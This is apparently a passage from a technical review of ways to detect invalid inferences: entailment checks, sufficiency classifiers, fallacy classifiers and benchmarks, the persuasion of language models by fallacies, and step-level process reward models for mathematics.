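The third stage accepts "a tiger is walking" as proof of "a tiger is moving", which an exact prover could not do without another premise. But similarity is symmetric, so the stage would also accept "a tiger is moving" as proof of "a tiger is walking", even though the tiger might be running. Tolerating differences in wording therefore lets some non sequiturs through.

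Feng and Hunter tested the system on Habernal's arguments and on short stories with a missing middle. The figures below are the shares of good arguments that the solver accepted.

| Added premises | Stories | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28% |
| The dataset's own correct premise | 52% | 29% |
| One generated statement | 62% | 48% |
| Two generated statements | 66% | 50% |
| Three generated statements | 72% | 56% |

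The dataset's own premises, which are the right answers to the multiple-choice task, barely helped. So the solver probably depends more on how closely the added statements match the wording of the premise and claim than on whether they are good reasons. The table also covers only arguments that should pass, so it gives no false acceptance rate to compare with the gains.

In a follow-up, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) sorted 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts into support, attack and no relation. Accuracy was 43% without generated premises, 51% with one and 56% with four, compared with 33% for guessing. However, they gave the language model the correct label before it wrote the premises, and they generated none for the unrelated pairs. Part of the gain may come from this help, which a detector would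 not have. They also count every support link as an entailment, although a writer can offer a reason that fails to establish the claim.

Neither study had people judge whether the generated premises were acceptable, and some are doubtful. To get from "landfills produce a lot of odour" to "landfills are bad for handling our trash", the model generated a chain that started with odour indicating poor decomposition and continued through harmful gases, air pollution and health hazards. A single premise, that odour is a negative environmental impact, would have served better. Longer chains gave the solver more statements to use in a proof, but each extra link adds a claim that someone has to check.

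### Relevance, acceptability and sufficiency

Informal logicians evaluate arguments without requiring deductive validity. Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair proposed three criteria in 1977, which Weir and colleagues explain as follows. A premise is relevant if its truth makes a difference to the truth of the conclusion. For example, the fact that birds have wings is more relevant to whether they can fly than the fact that the earth has oxygen, even though birds need oxygen. A premise is acceptable if it is true, or if the writer and the audience both believe it. The premises are sufficient if together they give enough grounds to make the conclusion reasonable to believe.

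Non sequiturs fail on relevance or sufficiency. Dowden's example of advising someone not to buy a television because it is Tuesday fails on relevance. The premise in step 4 of the museum chain is acceptable and perhaps slightly relevant, but not sufficient.

Blair later described sufficiency as a placeholder for whatever standard suits the situation. This leaves a classifier without a fixed target to learn.

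The best-known dataset for sufficiency consists of 1,029 arguments from 402 student essays. Christian Stab and Iryna Gurevych published its labels in 2017, marking 681 arguments as sufficient and 348 as insufficient. In *Assessing the Sufficiency of Arguments through Conclusion Generation*, Gurcke, Alshomary and Wachsmuth (2021) trained the language model RoBERTa on these labels and varied which parts of each argument they gave it.

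| What the classifier saw | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Premises and conclusion, marked as such | 0.885 |
| Premises only | 0.875 |
| Conclusion only | 0.553 |
| Human annotators, on a subset | 0.883 |

The top score matches human performance, but in the second row, the classifier scored almost as well without seeing the conclusion. Whether premises suffice depends on the conclusion, so this result undermines the top score as evidence that the classifier judges sufficiency. Gurcke and colleagues suggest that it learned to recognise good premises, since students who write them also tend to draw conclusions that follow. Such a classifier would miss most non sequiturs with well-written premises. Hiding the conclusion is an easy test for any detector. If the score hardly changes, the detector isn't judging the inference.

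The original idea was to have a language model write a conclusion from the premises and compare it with the student's. In one essay, the premises describe how playing the guitar cheers the student up, and the student concludes that everyone should develop a hobby. The model concluded that playing an instrument is very important to the writer, which is much closer to what the premises support. For 29 of 50 insufficient arguments, the model produced a conclusion that the premises supported, so the method is useful for showing a writer how far a conclusion overreaches. But it did not improve classification, probably because many conclusions can follow from the same premises, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the student's is wrong.

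The 2022 Workshop on Argument Mining held a shared task that tested the link more directly. Teams predicted whether a conclusion was valid (it followed from the premise) and whether it was novel (it added something to the premise). The distinction matters because a conclusion that merely repeats its premise is trivially valid. One team found that prompting GPT-3 worked best for validity, while a specially trained model worked best for novelty.

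More recent models still do poorly at judging argument quality in general. GPT-4.1, the best of the 11 models that Ajjour and colleagues tested, averaged 0.48 on nine tasks such as rating and ranking arguments. This was its lowest score on any of the benchmark's five skills. None of these tasks isolates sufficiency, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are only a loose lower limit on what current models can do. Some failures came from favoring certain answers. When asked whether one argument was better or worse than another, Mistral's 22-billion-parameter model answered "better" 89% of the time.

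### Turning the criteria into an entailment rubric

Weir and colleagues adapted the three criteria to judge whether two or three premises establish a hypothesis. Annotators score each premise from 1 to 5 for relevance, redundancy and, for science questions, factual truth. They then score the whole argument for sufficiency. Any logical error limits the sufficiency score to 2. A missing fact limits it to 4 if a ten-year-old would supply the fact in context, and to 3 otherwise. A sufficiency score of 4 or 5 counts as entailment.

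As a practical test, a premise can be left unstated if a ten-year-old could supply it. In the museum chain, a ten-year-old could fill the gap in step 5 but not the one in step 4.

Annotators using the rubric had higher raw agreement than those for the two earlier datasets, and also a higher Krippendorff's alpha (0.53 against 0.34 and 0.31). The rubric probably explains much of the difference, but two other factors may also have contributed: four of the researchers did the annotation themselves, and the arguments differed between datasets.

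GPT-4 and ChatGPT had written the arguments, and only 27% passed. The other 73% were not necessarily non sequiturs. About half of all the arguments had a premise with little relevance, and over a third had a redundant one. Some were written to support wrong answers. In the science set, a false premise was enough to fail an argument even if the conclusion followed from it. The researchers did not score factual truth for questions about Wikipedia, and without that score, some arguments for wrong answers passed because their false premises entailed the hypothesis.

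The rubric also helped models. The error rates below are for the science questions. They are converted from the published precision and recall, and are approximate because the conversion assumes that 27% of the science arguments were good, as in the whole dataset.

| Checker | Bad arguments missed | Good arguments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a simpler prompt | 40% | 28% |
| GPT-4 with the rubric and examples | 27% | 10% |
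| RoBERTa trained on other entailment data | 35% | 32% |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-4's rubric scores | 10% | 43% |

With the rubric, GPT-4 missed fewer bad arguments and also rejected fewer good ones, whereas most of the changes to symbolic checkers reduced one of these errors but increased the other. The small RoBERTa model became much stricter than GPT-4, its teacher. Weir and colleagues wanted this, because their system searches for proofs and can usually find another argument if the filter rejects a good one. They put RoBERTa and a ChatGPT model trained in the same way into that system, and its accuracy on one set of science questions rose from 73% to 79%.

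### Noise or different standards

A majority vote will recover the right label if disagreement about sufficiency is only noise. But if annotators apply different standards, the vote hides that difference, and a detector trained on the resulting labels learns the standard of whichever group supplied most of the annotations.

Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, compared three groups who had rated the same 304 online arguments. Krippendorff's alpha for cogency, which combines acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, was 0.37 among experts, 0.23 among students and 0.10 among crowd workers. Pooling experts and students lowered it to 0.11.

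Judging by the average ratings for overall quality, both explanations seem partly right. Individual crowd workers agreed with each other very little, but their average ratings roughly followed the experts', as one would expect if much of their disagreement were noise that averaging cancels out. Students agreed with each other more, yet their averages were almost unrelated to the experts'. They may have shared a standard of their own, although differences in training or instructions could produce the same pattern. Romberg and colleagues caution that they did not separate mistakes from legitimate differences of opinion.

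Disagreement between annotators seems to be mostly noise in the work of Weir and colleagues. When they discussed the arguments on which their verdicts differed, they found that the vast majority of disagreements were slips, such as overlooking one of the conditions. But their rubric had already settled the hard question of how much a reader may fill in. High agreement shows that annotators applied the same standard, but doctors or judges might choose a different one. Weir and colleagues needed slightly different rules even for science questions and questions about Wikipedia.

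Disagreement between annotators can also be useful for training. Pastor and Oostdijk found that models trained on the spread of annotators' answers could outperform models trained on the majority label, with the largest gains on the tweets that annotators found hardest. A detector trained this way could report that about 60% of readers would accept a step, which is more informative than a flag. Recording which premise each annotator added would help even more, because two people who disagree about step 4 may both be reasoning well if one of them assumes, from local experience, that museums run the cafés next door.

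### When a model wrote the argument

Most of these datasets contain human writing, and some of what classifiers learn from it may not carry over to text written by language models. In student essays, good premises tend to accompany good conclusions. A language model can write fluent, accurate premises for a conclusion that doesn't follow from them, so a classifier that relies on the quality of the premises may miss the non sequitur.

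Charitably filling in an unstated premise is also harder to justify when a language model wrote the reasoning. With a student or a debater, the reader is trying to recover something the writer believed, and can ask them about it. A language model will also answer, but its answer is poor evidence of what it relied on. In the first of the studies by Feng and Hunter, DeepSeek V3.2 followed a prompt to write two sets of statements from the same premise, one leading to the claim and the other leading away from it. A model that can connect almost any premise to a claim on request can also supply a plausible premise for a step it reached in some other way.

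How charitably to read an argument therefore depends on the purpose of the check. A reader checking whether the conclusion is well supported can add any premise that is common knowledge, whoever wrote the argument. But if the aim is to learn how the model reached its conclusion, the reader should treat an added premise as a guess and keep it separate from what the model wrote.

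## Fallacy classifiers

Another way to check an everyday argument is to compare it with a fallacy taxonomy, a list of known mistakes that usually includes a definition and an example of each. Aristotle described 13 fallacies, and some modern lists have more than 300. A fallacy classifier takes a piece of text and returns a label from the list, such as "circular reasoning" or "false dilemma". Some can also return "no fallacy".

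### Fallacies and failed inferences

Jin, Lalwani and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Fallacy Detection*, introduced LOGIC, a dataset with 13 fallacy labels. Three of its examples, slightly reworded, are:

1. If Joe eats greasy food, he will feel sick. Joe feels sick, so he must have eaten greasy food. (Deductive fallacy)
2. J. K. Rowling is a wonderful writer because she writes so well. (Circular claim)
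3. They say we should cut the defence budget. They want to leave our nation completely defenceless. (Fallacy of extension, usually called a straw man)

The first is a true non sequitur. Logicians call its form affirming the consequent:

A → B, B, therefore A

The flu would also make Joe feel sick, so both premises can be true while the conclusion is false.

In the second example, the conclusion does follow, because it means nearly the same thing as the premise and every statement entails itself (p ⊢ p). A theorem prover would accept the argument, though it won't persuade anyone who doubts that Rowling writes well.

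The fault in the third example is that the writer misreports what the opponents want. A detector can't confirm this without knowing what they actually proposed. If the writer then concluded that the opponents' position is dangerous, that step could be valid.

Other fallacy labels cover arguments that are sometimes good. LOGIC's examples of a "fallacy of credibility" include believing in ghosts because a professor of astronomy does. But Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) point out in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* that an argument about the climate is good if it cites a climatologist but not if it cites a talk-show host. Both versions use the same argumentation scheme but differ in whether the person cited is an expert on the subject.

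*MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) defines a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion, which would make every fallacy a non sequitur in the strict sense. The paper's taxonomy doesn't fit this definition, because it includes circular reasoning. Its example is that we know God exists because he made everything, but that premise does entail the conclusion, since God must exist to have made everything.

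Many bad inferences also have no name. Step 4 of the museum chain, which infers that the café is closed because the museum is, doesn't clearly match any of LOGIC's 13 labels. In *Follow My Lead*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) use a list of 232 fallacies that includes "Non Sequitur", but they note that this label overlaps with narrower ones. The label also means only that the conclusion doesn't follow.

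Jin and colleagues' own classifier is designed to classify arguments by form rather than subject. It replaces repeated phrases with placeholders, so that Joe's argument becomes roughly "If A, then B. B, therefore A." An NLI model then tests whether this text entails a description of each fallacy's form, which is different from testing whether Joe's conclusion follows from his premises.

This classifier reached an F1 of 59% on LOGIC, compared with 53% for the best ordinary classifier. Its lowest score was 26%, on deductive fallacies, the label closest to a non sequitur. It scored highest on appeals to popularity and personal attacks, at 79% each, probably because these often contain telltale words, such as "everyone" or an insult.

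### What the datasets leave out

| Dataset | Labelled texts | Source | Fallacy labels | Texts without a fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIC | 2,449 | Student quizzes and other teaching websites | 13 | None |
| LOGICCLIMATE | 1,079 | News articles about climate change | 13 | None |
| MAFALDA | 200 | Reddit (124), Jin and colleagues' data (59), US political debates (17) | 23 | 63 |

LOGIC contains only fallacious texts, so it can test whether a classifier names fallacies correctly but not how often it labels sound reasoning as fallacious. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) adds non-fallacious examples from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset built from photo captions. But the captions differ from LOGIC's quiz questions in subject and style, so a detector could tell the two apart without judging any reasoning.

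MAFALDA does contain texts without a fallacy, and it also allows for disagreement about labels. One of its examples is the argument that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. Annotators could call this false causality, if they think the two results are unrelated, or causal oversimplification, if they think the first win helps but isn't enough. Helwe and colleagues accept either answer. Their score for a predicted passage p with label l, compared with an annotated passage g that has a set of acceptable labels L, is

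C = (|p ∩ g| / h) × [l ∈ L]

The bracket equals 1 if the label is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The fraction measures how many sentences the two passages share, where h is the length of p for precision and the length of g for recall. If a detector marks two sentences as false causality and the annotators marked only the first, the detector's precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1.

GPT-3.5 was the best of the models Helwe and colleagues tested, with an F1 of 0.63 for finding fallacious passages but only 0.14 for naming the fallacy. Four people who labelled 20 of the texts averaged 0.75 and 0.19 on the same tasks. The models are old, but the human scores show that people often disagree about which fallacy a passage contains, even under a generous scoring rule. Helwe and colleagues warn against using such models to flag text without a manual check.

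MAFALDA's 63 texts are also a weak test of false alarms. Singh and colleagues had two annotators read all of them and found that 52% contained no argument. Only one was a good argument that used the same scheme as one of the fallacies they studied, like the climate argument that cites a climatologist. They found 3 such arguments in 183 texts sampled from four datasets.

To supply the missing cases, they took fallacious comments from CoCoLoFa, a dataset of comments on news stories, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two new arguments for each: one that used the fallacy's scheme correctly, and one meant to be a good argument on the same topic with a different scheme. The table shows how often detectors flagged CoCoLoFa's non-fallacious comments and the new arguments that used the fallacy's scheme correctly.

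| Detector | CoCoLoFa's non-fallacious comments flagged | Good arguments with a fallacy's scheme flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on CoCoLoFa | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

Three human annotators checked a sample of 72 good arguments and confirmed 67, so few of these flags can be correct. When an argument used a different scheme from the original comment, ModernBERT gave it the fallacy label for the new scheme 85.9% of the time and the original comment's label only 0.4% of the time. This helps explain the errors, because the model had learned to recognise schemes but not to distinguish good uses of a scheme from bad ones.

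However, the flag rates depend on the prompt. When asked only whether a text was fallacious, and not for the type of fallacy, all three general models flagged the good arguments less often than the comments in CoCoLoFa. The artificial arguments also can't show how many false alarms to expect in practice. Naturally occurring examples are scarce, but ModernBERT flagged 7 of the 13 that the annotators confirmed.

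### Rules, patterns and proofs

Recent methods try to make the choice of label more systematic. Wang and colleagues turned the definitions of 232 fallacies into yes-or-no questions. For affirming the consequent, these might ask whether the text contains an "if ... then" statement, whether it asserts the "then" part, and whether it concludes the "if" part. The procedure is:

1. The model answers each fallacy's questions and looks for a fallacy whose expected answers all match.
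2. It looks up which other fallacies models often confuse with that one, and answers their questions too.
3. It compares the matches and chooses the best.

The test had one example of each fallacy.

| What the model had | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 42.2% | 44.0% | 43.5% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 55.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% |
| Questions and list of confusable fallacies | 62.9% | 47.8% | 52.2% |

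The questions alone helped only Claude. Adding the list helped all three models, but Wang and colleagues had compiled it from the models' mistakes on the same 232 examples, so the method would probably do worse on new text than the last row suggests. The models also didn't reliably work through all the questions, even though the prompt required it.

In *Beyond Logical Forms*, Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026) derive the rules from examples instead. First, Llama 3.3 70B explains why each training example in LOGIC fits its label. Next, o4-mini reads the examples and explanations for each label and extracts general patterns, keeping words such as "because" and replacing the subject matter with placeholders. One pattern is "Asserting P is true because it has not been disproven". The classifier's prompt includes these patterns, usually three to six per label.

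GPT-4o's accuracy on LOGIC rose from 62.7% to 73.2% with the patterns, and to 73.5% when it had to choose a pattern before a label. The best result, 74.2%, came from o4-mini with patterns and similar solved examples. In a separate test, o4-mini's first choice was right 66.7% of the time, but its top five choices included the right label 88.5% of the time, so many of its errors were between labels that both seemed to fit. In one example, a doctor defends a drug by saying that the department has long used it as standard practice, with satisfactory results. The LOGIC label is irrelevant authority, while o4-mini chose appeal to popularity. Neither label shows whether the department's experience is good enough evidence for using the drug.

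Circular reasoning was the easiest fallacy for all the models to identify. High accuracy on LOGIC therefore comes partly from recognising circular arguments, which a detector of non sequiturs should not flag because their conclusions follow from their premises.

*ForEx* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's explanations for its fallacy labels. The model gives a text up to three labels and explains each one, and the system translates the explanations into Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. If the code fails, Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the error message to revise it, up to four times. On average, 37% of the translations passed at first and 99% passed after up to four revisions. The researchers then compared the model's labels with human ones for 107 sentences from LOGICCLIMATE. Across 15 model configurations, 90% to 98% of the labels had a passing proof, but only 18%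 to 23% also matched a human label.

The proofs pass easily because the model supplies their premises. For example, the data includes the remark that very strange things are happening on Earth. The premises of the Lean version are that the evidence is vague, that the claim is unspecific and draws a broad conclusion, and that any such claim is a faulty generalisation, so the label follows immediately. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, a pass shows only that the label follows from the encoded premises, not that those premises describe the original sentence correctly.

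The low agreement with human labels is also partly due to the labels themselves. GPT-5 produced 290 labels for the 107 sentences, but most sentences had only one human label, so many of GPT-5's labels could not have matched. Some human labels are also hard to understand. One sentence labelled "intentional fallacy" states only that a man called Barrie now works at a climate institute in Canberra. Fourteen of the 15 configurations found no fallacy in it. The annotators had the whole article and may have based the label on something elsewhere in it.

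### When fallacies persuade models

A language model that checks arguments might be persuaded by them. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use LoFa, a set of 1,952 factual questions and 19,492 fallacious arguments of ten types, to test how easily this happens. One question is which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. The answer is oxygen, but a fallacious argument for silicon might be that sand is mostly silicon dioxide.

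The test first asks the model the question and continues only if the answer is right. It then presents the false claim without any argument and stops if the model accepts it. In the remaining cases, the model reads up to three fallacious arguments and answers the question again after each one. The score after k arguments is

LFR@k = |V ∩ R_k| / |V|

V is the set of cases that reach the last stage, and R_k is the set in which the model is still right or unsure after k arguments. After three arguments, average resistance was about 60% for the smallest Llama 3.1 model, 77% for the largest, 84% for GPT-4 and 89% for DeepSeek-V3. Equivocation, which changes the meaning of a word partway through an argument, was especially effective against the largest Llama model, which resisted it only 29% of the time. GPT-4 was most vulnerable to appeals to authority, scoring 39% on one of the four question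 sets and 71% to 79% on the others. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points, but not to appeals to authority.

All of these models are now old. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of bad logic, because the argument writers could use false evidence invented by another model. A model might change its answer because of that evidence rather than the fallacy. A fairer comparison would use the same false evidence in an argument without a fallacy.

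An earlier study, *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023), compared fallacious with logical arguments. Fallacious arguments wrongly convinced GPT-3.5 41% more often than logical ones did, and GPT-4 69% more often. But the debates were on controversial topics, and Shen and colleagues object that a model isn't necessarily making an error when it changes its position on a question with no right answer.

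### Fallacy labels on model-written reasoning

There is little evidence on how well fallacy classifiers work on chains of thought. *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (2024) reports fallacies in 21 of 100 arguments that ChatGPT wrote on various topics. But these were arguments for a position, and a model working towards an answer may make different mistakes.

*Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025) uses a classifier trained on the LOGIC dataset to label fallacies in simulated discussions between language models. The most common labels included appeals to authority, irrelevant premises and circular reasoning. LOGIC contains no good arguments, so the classifier never learned to recognise them, and some of these labels may be false alarms.

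Fallacy labels are more informative when they come with a quotation of the inference they describe, because readers can check the quotation even if the label is debatable. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which studies models that diagnose faults in cloud computing systems, includes a category for invalid inferences, such as concluding that a whole service is down from a single error on one server. Its guidelines require annotators to quote the premises and conclusion, then score the problem from 1, for a minor slip, to 5, when there are three or more hypotheses and all contain fallacies.

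In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoid the labelling problem by giving 38 models 383 formal puzzles for which a theory of human reasoning predicts specific wrong answers. More capable models were not more accurate, but a larger share of their errors matched the predicted human fallacies (a correlation of 0.36). Reversing the order of the premises reduced these fallacies in many models. This is evidence that models make some recognisably human mistakes, but it comes from their answers rather than the steps they wrote.

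Performance on textbook examples transfers unevenly to other human writing. Jin and colleagues' classifier scored 59% on LOGIC but 27% on LOGICCLIMATE, and further training on climate examples raised the latter score only to 29%. The odd climate labels may explain part of the drop. Patterns that Papadopulos and colleagues extracted from LOGIC raised o4-mini's accuracy from 82.8% to 84.7% on Reddit comments but lowered it from 67.3% to 65.5% on election debates. Patterns extracted from the debates raised accuracy on them to 74.1%.

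A chain of thought is probably further from the training examples than either of these. About a third of LOGIC consists of personal attacks and appeals to popularity, emotion or authority, which should be rare in a solution to a physics problem. Steps in such a solution are more likely to fail because the writer overlooked a case or applied a rule where it doesn't hold, and these mistakes often have no fallacy name. Nobody seems to have published the direct test, which would be to run a fallacy classifier on steps that people have labelled for validity, such as those of Sadeddine and Suchanek, and count its misses and false alarms.

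## Step-level verifiers trained on mathematics

There are almost no labelled chain-of-thought steps for training fallacy classifiers, but researchers in mathematics have hundreds of thousands, so they can train a model to score steps directly. This is called a process reward model (PRM) because developers also use its scores as rewards when training other models to write solutions. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution a single score and learns only from whether final answers were right.

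A PRM is given no definition of "follows from" and learns whatever distinguishes steps labelled correct from those labelled incorrect. What it can detect therefore depends on where the labels came from.

### From labelled steps to scores

The usual recipe has four stages:

1. Cut each solution into steps, normally at line breaks.
2. Give each step a label y, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one.
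3. Take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs one number at the end of each step. A sigmoid function, σ, squeezes this number into a score r between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score of step t as

r_t = σ(f(x, s_1, ..., s_t))

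where x is the problem and f is the language model. The model reads everything written so far, so nobody has to list the step's premises. The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ_t [y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)]

Suppose Ana buys three museum tickets at 12 euros each and pays with a 50-euro note. A solution first calculates that the tickets cost 36 euros, then that her change is 50 − 36 = 24 euros. The correct change is 14 euros, so the steps are labelled 1 and 0. If the PRM scores them 0.95 and 0.30, the loss is −log 0.95 − log 0.70, or about 0.41. If it had scored the second step 0.90, the loss would be about 2.35, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first set of scores correctly flags the second step.

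### Three sources of labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, the first large set of human labels, which was built at OpenAI. It has about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition problems. A model derived from GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress towards the answer. They marked all other steps negative. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step, so the set contains few examples of reasoning after a mistake. The researchers mostly chose solutions that their current PRM rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because each had to contain at least one step the PRM had misjudged.

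Human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with sampled continuations. A second model, the completer, takes the solution up to a given step and finishes it N times. If the finished solutions give the answers a_1, ..., a_N and the correct answer is a*, the soft label is the share that are right:

y_soft = (number of a_j equal to a*) / N

The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation is right and 0 if none is. If six of eight continuations are right, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. If only one is right, the soft label is 0.125 but the hard label is still 1.

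Hard labels therefore get more lenient as N grows. If the completer has a 20% chance of recovering from a bad step, the step gets a hard label of 1 about 59% of the time with four continuations and 83% of the time with eight. Wang, Li and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps from grade-school maths solutions by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more. They also tried an NLI model, which accepted a step if it matched a step of a reference solution by entailment. This method was 61% accurate with DeBERTa and 76% accurate with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, while labels from the continuations of a Llama 2 of the same size were 85% accurate.

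The remaining source is a stronger language model that judges each step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained similar PRMs on labels from all three sources. In the table, the middle columns show first-error F1 on ProcessBench. The last column shows how often the solution the PRM picked as the best of eight had the right answer, averaged over seven problem sets.

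| Source of labels | Training samples | F1, grade-school problems | F1, hardest olympiad-level set | F1, average of four sets | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (new data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Stronger model (same new data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
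| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best error detection with the least data. The last column ranks the sources quite differently, and every figure in it is below the 66.2% that a plain majority vote among the eight answers achieves. This helps to explain an apparent conflict with the Math-Shepherd paper, where continuation labels beat PRM800K on competition problems. That comparison counted right answers, not located errors. (Wang, Li and colleagues also had four times as much data, and their solutions came from the same kind of model that they were testing.)

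Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions on which the continuations and the stronger model agreed about where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the stronger model's labels.

### A high score for a step that does not follow

A continuation label estimates the probability that the completer reaches the right answer from here. Whether the step follows from its premises is a different matter, and the two can come apart in both directions. Take two problems that ask whether a number is prime:

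| Step | Does it follow? | Right answers in eight continuations | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "97 is odd, so 97 is prime." | No, since 9 and 15 are odd too | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| "8,051 ends in 1 and its digits add up to 14, so it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5." | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts are invented but plausible. In the first row, 97 is prime, so every continuation accepts the bad inference and still gets the right answer. In the second, 8,051 is 83 × 97. A weak completer may check a few more small numbers, stop, and answer "prime" every time. A completer that tried every number up to 89 would find the factor 83, and the label would become 1 even though the step, and therefore its validity, had not changed.

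A worked example in the Math-Shepherd paper contains the first kind of mistake. In a Hungarian exam question, an arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The solution that the PRM chose from 256 candidates, which the paper presents as correct, gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, where d is the difference between consecutive terms. The correct sum is 108 + 15d, but the PRM scored this step 0.85. The mistake doesn't affect the answer, because the two sums are equal only if the seventh term, 18 + 6d, is zero, so d is −3 regardless of the sum of the first six terms.

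The ProcessBench results also show the opposite mistake, rejecting correct solutions. On the olympiad-level problems of OlympiadBench, Zhang and colleagues' PRM trained on the new continuation labels passed only 41% of the correct solutions, compared with 87% for the PRM trained on human labels. A likely cause is that completers often fail on hard problems even from a good start, so good steps are labeled as wrong and the PRM learns to reject them. It also located fewer of the errors, 13% compared with 36% for human labels. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data passed 94% of the correct solutions but located only 7% of the errors.

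Continuation labels are still sensible for their intended purpose, which is to help models reach right answers. Wang, Li and colleagues define a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer. Rewarding a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with scores based on this definition raised its accuracy on competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%. Problems arise when people treat the same score as a judgment of whether the inference is valid. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* concludes that errors which depend on the completer are unavoidable with this method, and proposes correcting the labels before and during training.

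Even PRMs trained on other labels can drift towards judging the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that many existing PRMs gave a large share of their lowest scores to the final step, which states the answer.

### Verifiers that write out a check

An ordinary PRM has to produce its score immediately after reading a step, with no room for working. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained language models to write a check first and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over K separate checks v_1, ..., v_K:

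r = (1/K) Σ_i P("Yes" | problem, solution, v_i)

They usually set K to 32. To create training data, they had Gemini 1.0 Pro check each solution against one that reached the right answer, and kept the checks whose verdict was correct. Without the comparison, many worthless checks would have survived, because a model that guesses is right half the time.

In one test problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to streaming services instead. Two of the services cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for buying both. One solution lists the price of the pair as $8 instead of $16. A conventional verifier scored this solution 0.999, while a generative verifier calculated the price itself and scored the solution 0.0015. Across the grade-school problems, using a generative verifier to choose among Gemini's solutions raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%.

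Written checks let a verifier use more computing time to improve its accuracy, by writing more checks, and let a reader see why it flagged an error. But the average score across checks can still be inconclusive. One solution simplified −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2, where the constant should be −13, and scored 0.438, so a cut-off of 0.4 would have passed it.

These verifiers judged whole solutions, so they are ORMs in the terminology used here. Later ones, including GenPRM, ThinkPRM and the StepWiser judges of Xiong and colleagues, apply the idea to single steps. StepWiser still learns from continuation labels, and writing out a check can't correct a misleading label. A judge rewarded for rejecting the step about 8,051 would learn to find fault with a valid inference.

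### ProcessBench and PRMBench

ProcessBench contains solutions written by twelve open models of the Qwen and Llama families to problems from four sets, ranging from grade school to olympiad level. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics, and they worked with reference solutions because many had hesitated without them. Zheng and colleagues told them to count calculation errors, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing justifications that affect validity. The annotators didn't record which kind of error they found, so a ProcessBench score doesn't show how many of the located errors were non sequiturs and how many were bad arithmetic.

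The scores below are average first-error F1. The prompted models are critics, general models asked to find the error without special training.

| Detector | Kind | Result published | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | PRM, continuation labels | 2024 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 2024 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 2024 | 61.9 |
| Reasoning State Propagation | PRM, some human labels plus final answers | 2026 | 65.8 |
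| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7-billion-parameter version | PRM, filtered automatic labels | 2026 | 70.5 |
| o1-mini | Prompted | 2024 | 87.9 |

The 2024 results in the table are out of date. OpenAI's o1-mini was a small reasoning model even then, so its score of 87.9 is best read as a minimum for current frontier models. That leaves at most 12 points for improvement, and some of those are probably unreachable, since the first three experts were unanimous on only 48% of the flawed solutions to the hardest problems. The small trained PRMs in the table could still gain about 30 points.

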